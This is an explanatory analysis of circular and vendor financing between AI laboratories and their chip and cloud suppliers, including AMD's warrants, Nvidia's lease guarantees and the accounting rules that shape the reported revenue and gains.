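At $200 a share, the warrant for 160 million shares is worth about $32 billion, ignoring the negligible one-cent exercise price. AMD hasn't published the price OpenAI pays for the chips, so the warrant's value as a percentage of that price has to be estimated. Quartz reports only that AMD's executives expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The table therefore uses three assumed prices for a gigawatt of AMD chips, $10 billion, $15 billion and $20 billion, which put six gigawatts at $60 billion, $90 billion and $120 billion.

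| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Share of $60 billion | Share of $90 billion | Share of $120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $16 billion | 27% | 18% | 13% |
| $200 | $32 billion | 53% | 36% | 27% |
| $300 | $48 billion | 80% | 53% | 40% |
| $400 | $64 billion | 107% | 71% | 53% |
| $500 | $80 billion | 133% | 89% | 67% |
| $600 | $96 billion | 160% | 107% | 80% |

The last batch of shares doesn't vest unless AMD's share price reaches $600, so only the last row shows what OpenAI could receive if the price rose no further. AMD blacked out the rest of the schedule, so the other rows are upper limits. For example, the schedule might have six equal batches, with price targets rising in even steps from $200 to $600. If AMD's shares then never rose above $400, OpenAI could earn only the first three batches, even if it bought all six gigawatts. Those 80 million shares would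 be worth $32 billion, half the amount in the table. At $15 billion per gigawatt, that is a 36% discount on the six gigawatts.

If AMD's shares reached $600, the warrant could be worth more than the chips. AMD's other shareholders wouldn't necessarily be worse off, because their roughly 1.6 billion shares would have gained about $640 billion in value since AMD traded at $200. The discount would cost them part of that gain. Investors evidently liked the deal, since AMD's shares rose as much as 37% on the morning of the announcement. That added about $100 billion to the company's value, slightly more than the warrant would be worth at $600.

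AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the arrangement as a sales discount for tax purposes, which is also the most sensible way to think about it, and AMD has to deduct the warrant's value from its reported revenue. Unlike an ordinary discount, which is fixed, this one grows with AMD's share price, so in 2025 neither OpenAI nor an outside observer could have known what OpenAI would end up paying for its chips.

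AMD was due to deliver the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI can't earn any shares until it does.

#### The Meta deal

AMD made a similar deal with Meta in February 2026. It again offered 160 million shares, according to its filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. The first batch vests after one gigawatt and the whole amount after six, with a final share price target of $600. Meta's first shares vest slightly earlier than OpenAI's, when AMD ships the chips rather than when it delivers them.

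The more important difference is that Meta can pay for chips out of its advertising profits, so it doesn't need to sell AMD shares to afford them, while OpenAI spends more than it earns. The same warrant is therefore closer to a plain volume discount for Meta and to financing for OpenAI.

If OpenAI and Meta buy all the chips in their deals and AMD's shares reach $600, they will receive a total of 320 million new shares, about a sixth of the enlarged company. The deals also affect each other, because a large order from Meta could raise AMD's share price, which would help OpenAI meet its share-price targets without buying any more chips.

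### Credits and discounted computing time

A cloud company can also invest in a laboratory by giving it cloud credits, which are prepaid computing time, in exchange for shares. The main difficulty is valuing the credits.

Suppose a cloud company invests $100 million in credits in a laboratory, and its list price is $4 per GPU-hour. The laboratory receives 25 million GPU-hours, and the companies will probably announce a $100 million investment. If the laboratory could have rented the same chips elsewhere for $2.50 an hour, the credits are worth $62.5 million to it. If the chips cost the cloud company $1.50 an hour to provide and would otherwise have stood idle, the investment costs it $37.5 million. In a shortage, the cloud company could have sold those hours to other customers, so its cost is closer to their market value.

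Cash combined with a spending commitment can have nearly the same effect as cloud credits. If a cloud company pays $4 billion for shares in a laboratory that must spend $4 billion on its cloud, the cash returns to the cloud company. The main differences are that the laboratory can use the cash for other things in the meantime and could breach its commitment and spend the money elsewhere, whereas credits can only be used on that company's cloud.

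A discount has a similar effect without any shares. The FTC staff found that Google publicly offered about 56% off some of its AI machines to customers who committed to three years. At a list price of $4 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 25 million GPU-hours, but with that discount it buys about 57 million. Dividing a laboratory's spending by the list price will therefore underestimate its computing. Credits are likely to lead to an overestimate of the laboratory's cash instead, because counting a $100 million investment in credits as cash includes money it can't spend on salaries or other suppliers.

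Microsoft's funding of OpenAI is the best-known deal to combine these methods. It began with $1 billion in 2019, when Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and had reached $13.75 billion by October 2024. Microsoft's published totals don't separate cash from computing time. FTC staff concluded that the cloud companies were to a significant extent investing by providing computing, because the laboratories had to spend so much of the money with their investors.

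Broadcom's $42 billion loan to Anthropic is a more explicit example. Anthropic can pay the quarterly rent on its chips with notes, but it can't draw any of the loan in cash under the contract. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. At 13%, $1 billion of rent would grow into a debt of about $1.9 billion after five years, compared with about $1.56 billion at 9%. Broadcom is in effect lending its customer the rent, and if Anthropic couldn't repay, Broadcom would have supplied the chips for nothing. Broadcom also guarantees other debts connected with Anthropic's chips, which belong with the guarantees and leases that support customers' borrowing.

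### What the FTC staff found

The FTC, which enforces US competition law, ordered five companies in January 2024 to provide documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff published their study a year later. By then, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in OpenAI and Anthropic.

The staff used the term "circular spending" for the requirement that a laboratory spend a large part of an investment on the investor's cloud. They thought cloud companies might use this requirement to limit their losses. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that if its partner couldn't raise more money, it would at least recover the cost of its equipment by renting the machines to others or using them itself, but this holds only while computing is scarce.

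At least one company had said publicly that different teams decided on the investment and on the cloud contract, but the staff found documents suggesting that several companies regarded the two as linked. One cloud company put the large spending commitment first in a list of its strategic reasons for a partnership. These documents are stronger evidence than the timing of announcements because they show the companies' internal reasoning, but they don't prove that the laboratories would have bought less computing without the investments.

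The partnerships also gave some laboratories discounts larger than certain publicly advertised ones. Any large buyer would expect to negotiate a lower price, and the staff didn't study the private discounts that cloud companies give to other big customers, so they couldn't tell whether the laboratories got special treatment because of the investments.

The laboratories also paid the cloud companies through revenue sharing. The staff confirmed that several of the partnerships included it but redacted the details. Under such a deal, a laboratory pays its supplier rent for computing plus part of what it earns by selling the results. The revenue share may be payment for cheap computing, in which case the rent alone understates what the computing costs.

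Cloud companies also received valuable information from their partner laboratories. One could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what AI infrastructure it would need. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some partners also exchanged engineers, and the cloud companies used the laboratories' feedback to design better chips.

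If a cloud company overpays for a laboratory's shares, the excess could be a discount on computing, but it could also be payment for information, access to models or keeping the laboratory away from a rival. This makes it harder to calculate a hidden discount from the share price. The contracts rarely price each part separately, and the companies may never have done so themselves.

Some terms restricted where the laboratories could sell. In at least one partnership, the laboratory couldn't release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. The staff warned that such terms, together with the spending commitments and the technical work of moving to another cloud, could make it harder for a laboratory to change suppliers.

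The study's documents end in September 2024, so parts of it are now out of date. OpenAI no longer buys only from Microsoft. AIStockWire counts signed contracts worth about $300 billion with Oracle and about $138 billion with Amazon, after Anthropic's minimum is subtracted from Amazon's total. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft has grown to $250 billion, about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by late 2024. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no public cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of that spending it could avoid.

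The staff blacked out or anonymised much of the study's evidence, covered only three partnerships and said that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported the report only in part. Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later. In August 2025 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), still considered the report's significance uncertain.

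## Guarantees and leases that support customers' borrowing

A company with a strong credit rating can help a weaker one borrow without handing over any money. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion to build a data centre for an AI laboratory. Lenders relying only on the laboratory's promise to pay rent might charge 9% interest or refuse to lend. If a highly rated chipmaker promises to cover part of their loss should the laboratory fail, they might accept 6%, which saves $300 million a year. Because the chipmaker has spent nothing, its capital expenditure and investments don't include this help, but the laboratory may get a building it couldn't otherwise have rented.

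### Ways to lend a credit rating

The chipmaker might promise that the building will still be worth a stated amount if the tenant leaves. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* compares this residual value guarantee to the structure behind a car lease. If the stated value is $1 billion and the owner can sell the building for only $700 million, the chipmaker pays the $300 million difference.

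A supplier can instead promise to buy any computing time that its customer fails to sell. A neocloud with such a promise can show lenders a minimum income before it has rented out any of its chips.

When the tenant itself has a high credit rating, as Microsoft does, its signed lease may be enough to support the developer's borrowing, because lenders will care more about the tenant's finances than the developer's.

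Developers often put buildings or chips into a special-purpose company that does nothing except own them and repay the loans used to buy them. If the company defaults, lenders can seize what it owns but usually can't pursue its owners for the rest of the debt. Lenders therefore depend heavily on the tenant's rent and on any guarantee of that rent.

### The Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17 that SB Energy, a developer whose investors include the Japanese group SoftBank, will build and own the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI is also an investor in SB Energy, and Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company.

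The guarantees cover leases on space and power that SB Energy will provide in nine phases, enough for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) said it expected the first phase in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028. Nvidia can choose to support roughly 3.8 gigawatts more. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on its phase begins, so Nvidia's exposure will rise as buildings open and then fall over each 20-year lease. Nvidia's total payments can't exceed $105 billion. Earlier reports had put the guarantee at roughly $250 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026).

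OpenAI pays the rent. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses payments and doesn't make them up in time. According to the broker INDmoney, Nvidia can then take over the lease, look for a new tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year while paying certain project costs.

Nvidia generally owes the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and the proceeds of a new lease or sale, according to the filing quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026). That minimum includes data-centre, power and transmission costs, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* explains. Nvidia also describes its support as covering defined portions of lease and power payments, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it concludes that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not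 OpenAI's debts.

#### A default, with invented rents

Suppose OpenAI's rent for the whole 4.25 gigawatts is $8 billion a year, or about $157 per kilowatt per month, and the guaranteed minimum is $5.25 billion for each year left on the lease. Over 20 years, the minimum comes to $105 billion, the same as the cap. For simplicity, this example ignores interest and has all nine phases start together.

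If OpenAI fails after five years, the guaranteed minimum for the remaining 15 years is $78.75 billion. Nvidia's payment depends on what happens to the site.

| What happens to the site | Amount recovered | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| A new tenant moves in at once and pays $6 billion a year | $90 billion | Nothing |
| The site is empty for one year, then earns $4 billion a year | $56 billion | $22.75 billion |
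| The site is empty for two years, then earns $2 billion a year | $26 billion | $52.75 billion |
| Nobody rents it and SB Energy sells it for $10 billion | $10 billion | $68.75 billion |

Even if a new tenant moves in immediately, SB Energy loses $2 billion a year of the original rent, because the guarantee covers only the minimum. Nvidia never reaches the cap in this example because five years of rent payments have already reduced its exposure.

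OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for whatever Nvidia pays. This promise is valuable if OpenAI misses some rent but stays in business. If OpenAI goes bankrupt and its creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would get back only $4.55 billion of a $22.75 billion payment.

The four outcomes aren't equally likely. The State of AI argues that the question is whether anyone else would want the site when a leading laboratory's failure has just triggered the guarantee. Nvidia answers in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that cloud companies, businesses and other laboratories all use its chips, so it could find another tenant. That answer is good if OpenAI fails because a competitor has taken its users, since the competitor might well want the site, but much weaker if demand for AI has fallen everywhere.

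The guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. Otherwise each one lasts until its lease ends.

#### What Nvidia gets in return

With limited exceptions, the site can hold only Nvidia's AI equipment. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and that the site could go through several generations in 20 years. The cap is 53% to 70% of that estimated revenue from one generation. Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 72% to 73% for its next fiscal year in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). At that margin, $150 billion of sales would leave about $109 billion after the cost of making the equipment. If OpenAI bought one generation and then failed, Nvidia could pay the entire cap and still have a little of that money left.

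That comparison is too favourable if Nvidia could have sold the same equipment to another customer, because the guarantee would then have added little profit. Nvidia expects to be short of supply at least until its 2028 fiscal year ends in January 2028, around when the first Ohio phase is due. The guarantee may therefore be most useful to Nvidia for securing sales after the shortage ends.

The revenue also depends on somebody paying for the chips. Nvidia's guarantee supports the land, power and building shells, but OpenAI or a company acting for it would still have to find $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of equipment. When the companies signed, SB Energy hadn't settled how to finance the campus itself but planned to use both shareholders' money and borrowing, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

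The deal is circular, whether or not it turns out to be profitable, because OpenAI gets the site with the help of Nvidia's credit and has to fill it with Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease. But Nvidia also says it is supporting the site because frontier laboratories often lack the credit to secure such sites on their own.

Its supplier-funded share is harder to calculate. Dividing the cap by one generation's sales gives 53% to 70%, but any payment would go to the landlord or its lenders, not towards chips, and Nvidia may never have to pay. It had made no guarantee payments by October 25, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), although the ceiling on all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion from $108.5 billion in August. In August it also promised credit support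 for nearly two gigawatts of computing at another laboratory, which it didn't name.

### Promises to neoclouds and their landlords

In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially valued at $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy any CoreWeave cloud capacity that other customers don't take. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips to provide that capacity, and Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave.

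Nvidia now makes such promises to neoclouds more generally. By July 2026 it had $36 billion of these commitments, which shrink as other customers or Nvidia's own researchers use the capacity. A neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever someone else offers a better price. Nvidia guarantees the neocloud a minimum income and, in return, can receive part of what it earns above that minimum.

Suppose a neocloud's chips could earn $1 billion a year, and Nvidia guarantees $600 million in return for 20% of anything above that. If outside customers pay $900 million, Nvidia receives $60 million. If they pay only $200 million, Nvidia pays $400 million for computing time for which there is little outside demand. The neocloud still has $600 million of revenue, three times what outside customers paid.

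Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was not making loans and that it would be paid twice, first for the hardware and then through its share of the rent. Both statements can be true of vendor financing, which includes guarantees as well as loans. In a slump, Nvidia would pay by the hour to use chips it had already sold.

Nvidia guaranteed a lease for Nscale, a British neocloud. It agreed to pay the landlord if Nscale defaulted, and in return it received warrants to buy Nscale's shares. A filing from late 2025 describes a deal of this kind with an unnamed partner, generally taken to be Nscale. Nvidia could owe up to $860 million, but the partner had put $470 million in escrow, which would cover part of the loss. Here the customer gave warrants to its supplier, the reverse of AMD's deal with OpenAI. The warrants are poor payment for the guarantee,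 because they would be worth little if Nscale defaulted.

By July 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed $3.5 billion of leases for neoclouds, with $712 million in escrow to protect it against default. As Nvidia guaranteed more leases, the share covered by escrow fell from about 55% of the maximum loss on the earlier guarantee to about 20% of the larger total.

Google has used its credit in much the same way. Fluidstack, a neocloud, was renting data-centre space from the bitcoin miner TeraWulf, and in August 2025 Google raised its guarantee of Fluidstack's lease obligations to $3.2 billion. In return, TeraWulf, which needed to borrow for construction, gave Google warrants that brought Google's potential stake in the company to about 14%. By mid-2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $43.8 billion of credit support to special-purpose data-centre companies, according to *How to Read an AI Headline*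 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Broadcom, which guarantees some debts connected with Anthropic's chips, had $29 billion of guarantees in total.

### Companies that exist to hold chips and debt

A special-purpose company can be set up just to own chips. In 2025, news reports described a $20 billion plan to supply xAI with Nvidia chips for a data centre in Memphis. A special-purpose company would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and borrow up to $12.5 billion. It would buy the chips and rent them to xAI for five years. Nvidia's cash would cover at most 10% of the purchase but would help attract the rest of the money.

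The lenders in such a deal depend on the resale value of the chips. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, argues that private lenders are financing the AI boom against collateral that loses value quickly, and predicts that the US government will end up bearing the risk. That prediction is speculative, but the lenders' exposure can be calculated. If the company repaid $12.5 billion at 9% in equal yearly instalments, it would pay $3.2 billion a year and still owe $8.1 billion after two years.

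If the tenant stopped paying at that point, the lenders could recover all they were owed by selling the chips for 41% of their original price. If the chips were depreciated over the six years that Google assumes for its servers, their book value after two years would be two-thirds of their cost, or $13.3 billion. But if newer chips and weak demand had cut the resale price to a quarter of the original, the lenders would get $5 billion and lose $3.1 billion. A residual value guarantee from the chipmaker would shift that loss to the chipmaker.

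In August 2026, Nvidia described partnerships with six firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone, that aim to raise over $500 billion from third parties for AI laboratories' infrastructure. By July, Nvidia had $3.3 billion of its own money in infrastructure financiers. It put its maximum loss on those that accounting rules treat as special-purpose companies at $4.7 billion, including money it had promised but not yet paid.

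US accounting rules require a company to include a special-purpose entity in its accounts if it controls the activities that most affect the entity's results and bears significant losses or gains from it. Nvidia concluded that it doesn't meet this test, so these entities' debts don't appear on its balance sheet.

Customers can use the same arrangement without a supplier's help. In 2025, Meta moved a Louisiana data-centre campus into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture borrowed to build the campus, and Meta leases it for an initial four years with options to extend. Because four years of rent wouldn't repay the lenders, Meta also guaranteed the value of the buildings, up to about $28 billion. The deal isn't circular, because Meta is the tenant and not a supplier, but it shows how a company can support a large debt while recording a small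 one.

Banks and private lenders hold the resulting debt. Lichtenberg, citing the Federal Reserve's November 2026 review, reports that the largest US banking groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI-related special-purpose companies, private credit funds and utilities. Creditors are asking for more clarity about how these lenders and project companies are connected, according to International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026).

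### The Federal Reserve's count

The same Fed review found that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had signed more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun. They also had more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees and similar commitments. Fed governor Michael Barr said their ordinary debt would probably exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. The European Central Bank counts more than $4 trillion in AI commitments off big technology companies' balance sheets, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

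Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. The parts are very unequal.

| Type of obligation | Amount in mid-2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $0.115 trillion | 4% |

The $105 billion Ohio guarantee came after these filings. Including it would raise the guarantees to about $220 billion, or 7% of the total. Most of the $3 trillion is what the seven companies have promised to rent or buy for themselves, so the whole sum should not be cited as the size of circular financing. The total also excludes OpenAI's rent in Ohio and all of Anthropic's commitments, because neither company is among the seven.

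The Fed warned that the total is "not directly comparable" with debt, partly because it is undiscounted, so it counts a dollar due in 2045 the same as a dollar due tomorrow. In the invented Ohio example, rent of $8 billion a year for 20 years adds up to $160 billion, but about $100 billion set aside at the start and earning 5% interest would cover it. A bank debt of $100 billion appears in the accounts as $100 billion, without the future interest, so adding $160 billion of rent to it would treat two similar burdens differently.

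Many of the payments are also conditional. A company must repay a bond, but it pays on a guarantee only if another company fails to pay. If Nvidia had a 10% chance of paying $50 billion, its expected cost would be $5 billion, although it could still lose the full amount. Purchase contracts differ from both because the buyer receives chips or electricity for its money.

Some obligations overlap. The total can include both Meta's rent and its guarantee for the same buildings in Louisiana. Meta might have to pay both, so adding them is reasonable for a worst case but not for an estimate of what it will spend. Nvidia's $279 billion of supply commitments probably cover parts for chips that other companies on the list have promised to buy.

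Little of this appears on a balance sheet. Companies generally record nothing for a lease until it begins or for a purchase until the seller delivers. US rules require a company to record a loss on a guarantee only when a payment becomes probable and the company can estimate the amount. It may also have to record the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly what an outsider would charge to take on the risk. Nvidia said that the fair value of its $3.5 billion of neocloud lease guarantees was "not significant". Meta judged that payments on its Louisiana guarantee were not probable and recorded no liability for them.

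## What a supplier's revenue shows about demand

A supplier's guarantees barely show in its accounts, but it reports the sales they support in full. When Nvidia delivers chips to a customer it has funded, it generally reports the same revenue as it would from a customer that paid out of its own profits. US accounting rules are meant to stop a supplier from reporting sales that have no business purpose, or from reporting the full price when it has refunded part of it. They don't require the supplier to work out whether the customer would have bought the chips without the funding.

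### When a funded sale counts

A seller can record revenue from a contract only if it has commercial substance, meaning the seller expects the contract to change the size, timing or risk of its future cash flows. Two carriers that swap nearly identical network capacity may fail this test, but a chipmaker that sells chips for cash easily passes, even if it invested in the buyer a week earlier.

To record a sale, the seller must think it probable that the customer will pay substantially all of what it owes. The customer's money can come from anywhere, so an investment by the seller can make a sale easier to record. For example, a laboratory that couldn't have afforded $10 billion of chips may be able to pay for them once the chipmaker has bought some of its shares.

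If a seller pays its customer, it has to subtract the payment from the sale price, unless the payment is for something distinct. In that case, it subtracts only the amount above fair value. Companies can't avoid this by signing two contracts, because accountants have to consider them together if the parties negotiated them as one deal.

Suppose a supplier sells chips for $10 billion and pays the buyer $3 billion for shares.

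| | Shares worth $3 billion | Shares worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price of the chips | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Discount hidden in the share price | None | $1 billion |
| Reported revenue | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Shares on the supplier's balance sheet | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Outside cash | $7 billion | $7 billion |

Outside cash is the customer's payment minus the money that the supplier put in. It is $7 billion whether the shares are worth $3 billion or $2 billion, so reported revenue exceeds it by 43% in the first case and 29% in the second. The supplier hasn't misreported anything, because it sold the chips at the stated price and owns shares worth the stated amount. But anyone who wants to know how much other people paid for AI computing should use the $7 billion.

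A fall in the share value after signing does not reduce revenue. If the shares were worth $3 billion at signing and $2 billion a year later, the supplier would still report $10 billion in revenue, along with a $1 billion investment loss. An investor who looks only at sales and operating profit would miss that loss. When the buyer is a private company, the supplier and its auditors have to estimate what the shares were worth at signing, which gives them some room to choose the value.

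The rules are harder to apply when the laboratory rents its chips, as most laboratories do. They cover payments to a company that buys the seller's goods from the seller's customer, but a laboratory that rents buys computing time, rather than chips, from a cloud company. Whether a chipmaker that overpaid for the laboratory's shares would have to reduce its chip revenue is therefore a matter of judgment.

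Nvidia's promises to rent neoclouds' unsold capacity raise a similar problem. Nvidia receives computing time for its money, so the payments don't reduce its chip revenue as long as it pays a fair rate. If rental prices fell far below the rate Nvidia had promised, its accountants might have to decide how much of each payment was a refund on the chips. Nvidia had $32 billion of these commitments in October 2026, down from $36 billion in July (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*).

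A seller also helps its customer by letting it pay later. US accounting rules require the seller to separate the interest from the price if the delay is long enough to matter, but the seller can skip this step when the delay is a year or less. In its report for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that it sometimes gives customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. At 5% interest, a $1 billion bill due in a year is worth about $952 million today, but Nvidia can report the whole $1 billion as revenue on delivery.

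### Warrants as discounts

AMD's warrants to OpenAI and Meta are payments to customers in shares instead of cash. Under US rules, a supplier deducts the value of such warrants from revenue as it delivers the goods. If AMD sold chips for $100 that cost $50 to make, and the customer earned $15 of warrants by buying them, AMD would report $85 of revenue and a gross margin of 41% instead of 50%. The newsletter Filings Digest (2026), which quotes the description of the warrants in AMD's May 2026 quarterly report, is mostly wrong to argue that AMD protects its gross margin by putting their cost on its balance sheet. A supplier can record an asset if it hands over shares before the customer buys anything, but it then has to subtract that asset from later revenue.

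The deductions should have had little effect on AMD's accounts up to June 2026. In February, AMD (2026) told investors that revenue from the Meta deal would begin in the second half of the year, at "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". AMD's first deliveries to OpenAI were due in the same period.

A supplier generally fixes a warrant's value when it grants the warrant. Suppose AMD valued OpenAI's warrant at $100 a share, half the market price, to allow for the chance that AMD's shares would miss their price targets. The warrant covers 160 million shares, so it would be worth $16 billion. If OpenAI bought all six gigawatts at an assumed $15 billion each, AMD would subtract that $16 billion from $90 billion in sales and report $74 billion in revenue over the life of the deal.

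AMD would still report $74 billion in revenue if its shares reached $600, although OpenAI's warrant would then be worth $96 billion, more than OpenAI had paid for the chips. If the shares missed their targets and OpenAI received only a few of them, AMD couldn't add the deduction for the warrant back to its revenue. So AMD's revenue could be far above or somewhat below what OpenAI effectively paid.

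AMD also has to predict how much its customers will buy, because it deducts from revenue only the batches of shares it expects them to earn through purchases. If it raised its forecast for OpenAI from one gigawatt to six, its reported revenue could change without any change in deliveries. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, clarified this treatment in 2025 because companies were applying the older wording differently. The update is mandatory for financial years beginning after December 15, 2026, so AMD must adopt it by its 2027 financial year.

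Nvidia, by contrast, received warrants in the July quarter that let it buy shares in publicly traded companies. It valued the warrants at $824 million. It put off recording most of the benefit, but any later change in their value goes directly into its investment income.

### Gains on stakes in laboratories

A supplier that owns shares in a customer can report a gain when those shares rise in value. The gain counts toward net income, the figure headlines often use, but not toward revenue or operating profit.

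Companies revalue most listed shares at the market price every quarter. They usually keep private shares at cost until a comparable sale, such as a new funding round, sets a new price. If a supplier bought $2 billion of a laboratory's shares and new investors later paid three times as much per share, the supplier would report a $4 billion gain without receiving any cash.

The supplier may also be one of those new investors, as Nvidia and Amazon were in OpenAI's $122 billion round. It then helps set the price that it and other investors use to revalue the shares they already hold.

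Amazon reported $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, when its net income was $21.2 billion. It has recorded increases in the value of its Anthropic convertible notes directly in shareholders' equity, keeping them out of net income until the notes convert into shares. If the remaining notes convert at close to the $146.2 billion at which Amazon valued them in September 2026, it could report a gain of more than $100 billion in a single quarter without renting out any more computing.

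Alphabet reported $10.7 billion of net gains on shares in the third quarter of 2025, just after a funding round tripled Anthropic's valuation to $183 billion. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic probably accounts for much of this, but Alphabet also owned shares in SpaceX and doesn't name the private companies behind its gains.

Microsoft's profits follow a different pattern because it uses the equity method, which generally applies when an investor has significant influence over a company but doesn't control it. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation. Under this method, an investor includes its share of the other company's profit or loss in its own results and doesn't revalue its stake at each funding round. OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025, although OpenAI's valuation was rising. In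 the next quarter, Microsoft had a net gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI, mainly because of the reorganisation.

The equity method partly corrects for circular spending. If OpenAI raises money from investors and spends an extra $10 billion of it on Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI's loss grows by $10 billion. Microsoft reports $10 billion more revenue, but it also subtracts $2.7 billion from its investment income because it owns 27% of OpenAI. If Anthropic did the same on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would report all the extra revenue and none of the loss, because it doesn't use the equity method for its Anthropic stake. The correction generally ends once losses have reduced the recorded value of the investment to zero, unless the investor has promised more money.

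Nvidia's investment gains came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July 2026, 17% of its profit before tax. Of that $23.7 billion, $12.5 billion came from listed shares it still held at the end of July. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so their combined contribution was at most the other $11.2 billion. Nvidia doesn't disclose the actual amount. Gains fell to $1.8 billion in the October quarter, after a loss of about $1 billion on private holdings, according to Osmonbekov.

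Gains on Nvidia's shareholdings can hide the growth of its business as well as exaggerate it. Its net income rose only 2% between the April and July quarters because these gains had halved, while its adjusted profit, which excludes them, rose 18%. Nvidia also could not readily have turned its holdings into cash, since at least $36.9 billion of the listed shares it held were under temporary sale restrictions in July.

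Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its shares a daily market price. Suppliers that own them will probably report larger swings in profit.

### Nvidia's holdings and customers

In its July report, Nvidia put its equity investments at $99 billion and its promises of further investment at $25 billion. Hudson Labs, which compares companies' filings, describes the $99 billion as stakes in private companies and infrastructure financiers. This can't be right, because Nvidia's results for the quarter show only $51.2 billion of holdings that don't trade publicly. Adding the $42.8 billion of listed shares in its current assets, and another $5.0 billion that it couldn't sell until as late as December 2027, gives about $99 billion, so the figure appears to cover both listed and unlisted holdings.

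The mistake exaggerates the growth in Nvidia's stakes. Hudson Labs compares the $99 billion in July with $22.3 billion in January 2026, which covers only unlisted stakes. Counted the same way as the July figure, the January total was $40 billion, so Nvidia's holdings grew to about two and a half times their January value, not more than four times.

By October 25, Nvidia had $44.2 billion of listed and $65.5 billion of unlisted holdings, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). That $109.7 billion total seems to omit the shares under the longer sales restriction. If those shares were still worth about $5 billion, Nvidia's holdings came to about $115 billion.

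The table gives the last three quarters. It leaves out the shares under the longer restriction in all three to make them comparable. The April holdings come from Nvidia's balance sheet for that quarter.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Spent on other companies' shares | Spending as share of revenue | Gains on shares | Net income | Holdings at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $26.6 billion | 33% | $15.9 billion | $58.3 billion | $73.6 billion |
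| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $15.8 billion | 16% | $7.8 billion | $59.7 billion | $93.9 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $15.7 billion | 14% | $1.8 billion | $65.3 billion | $109.7 billion |

Not all of these holdings are stakes in customers, because Nvidia also invests in infrastructure financiers and other companies. It doesn't publish the value of each stake. Its $30 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic account for at most $40 billion of what it has paid.

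Nvidia reports that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year, which began in late January 2026. But a direct customer is often a company that builds servers and sells them on. Companies with headquarters in Taiwan, where many server makers are based, bought $27.0 billion of Nvidia's products in the July quarter, 28% of the total and three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia warns that the final customers may be elsewhere.

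Nvidia estimates how much its indirect customers buy and says that some of them account for 10% or more of its revenue. It also says that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. OpenAI describes itself with the same phrase, so it is almost certainly the company Nvidia means. Nvidia doesn't publish the amount, which would be among the most useful figures for judging how much of its revenue depends on a laboratory it has funded.

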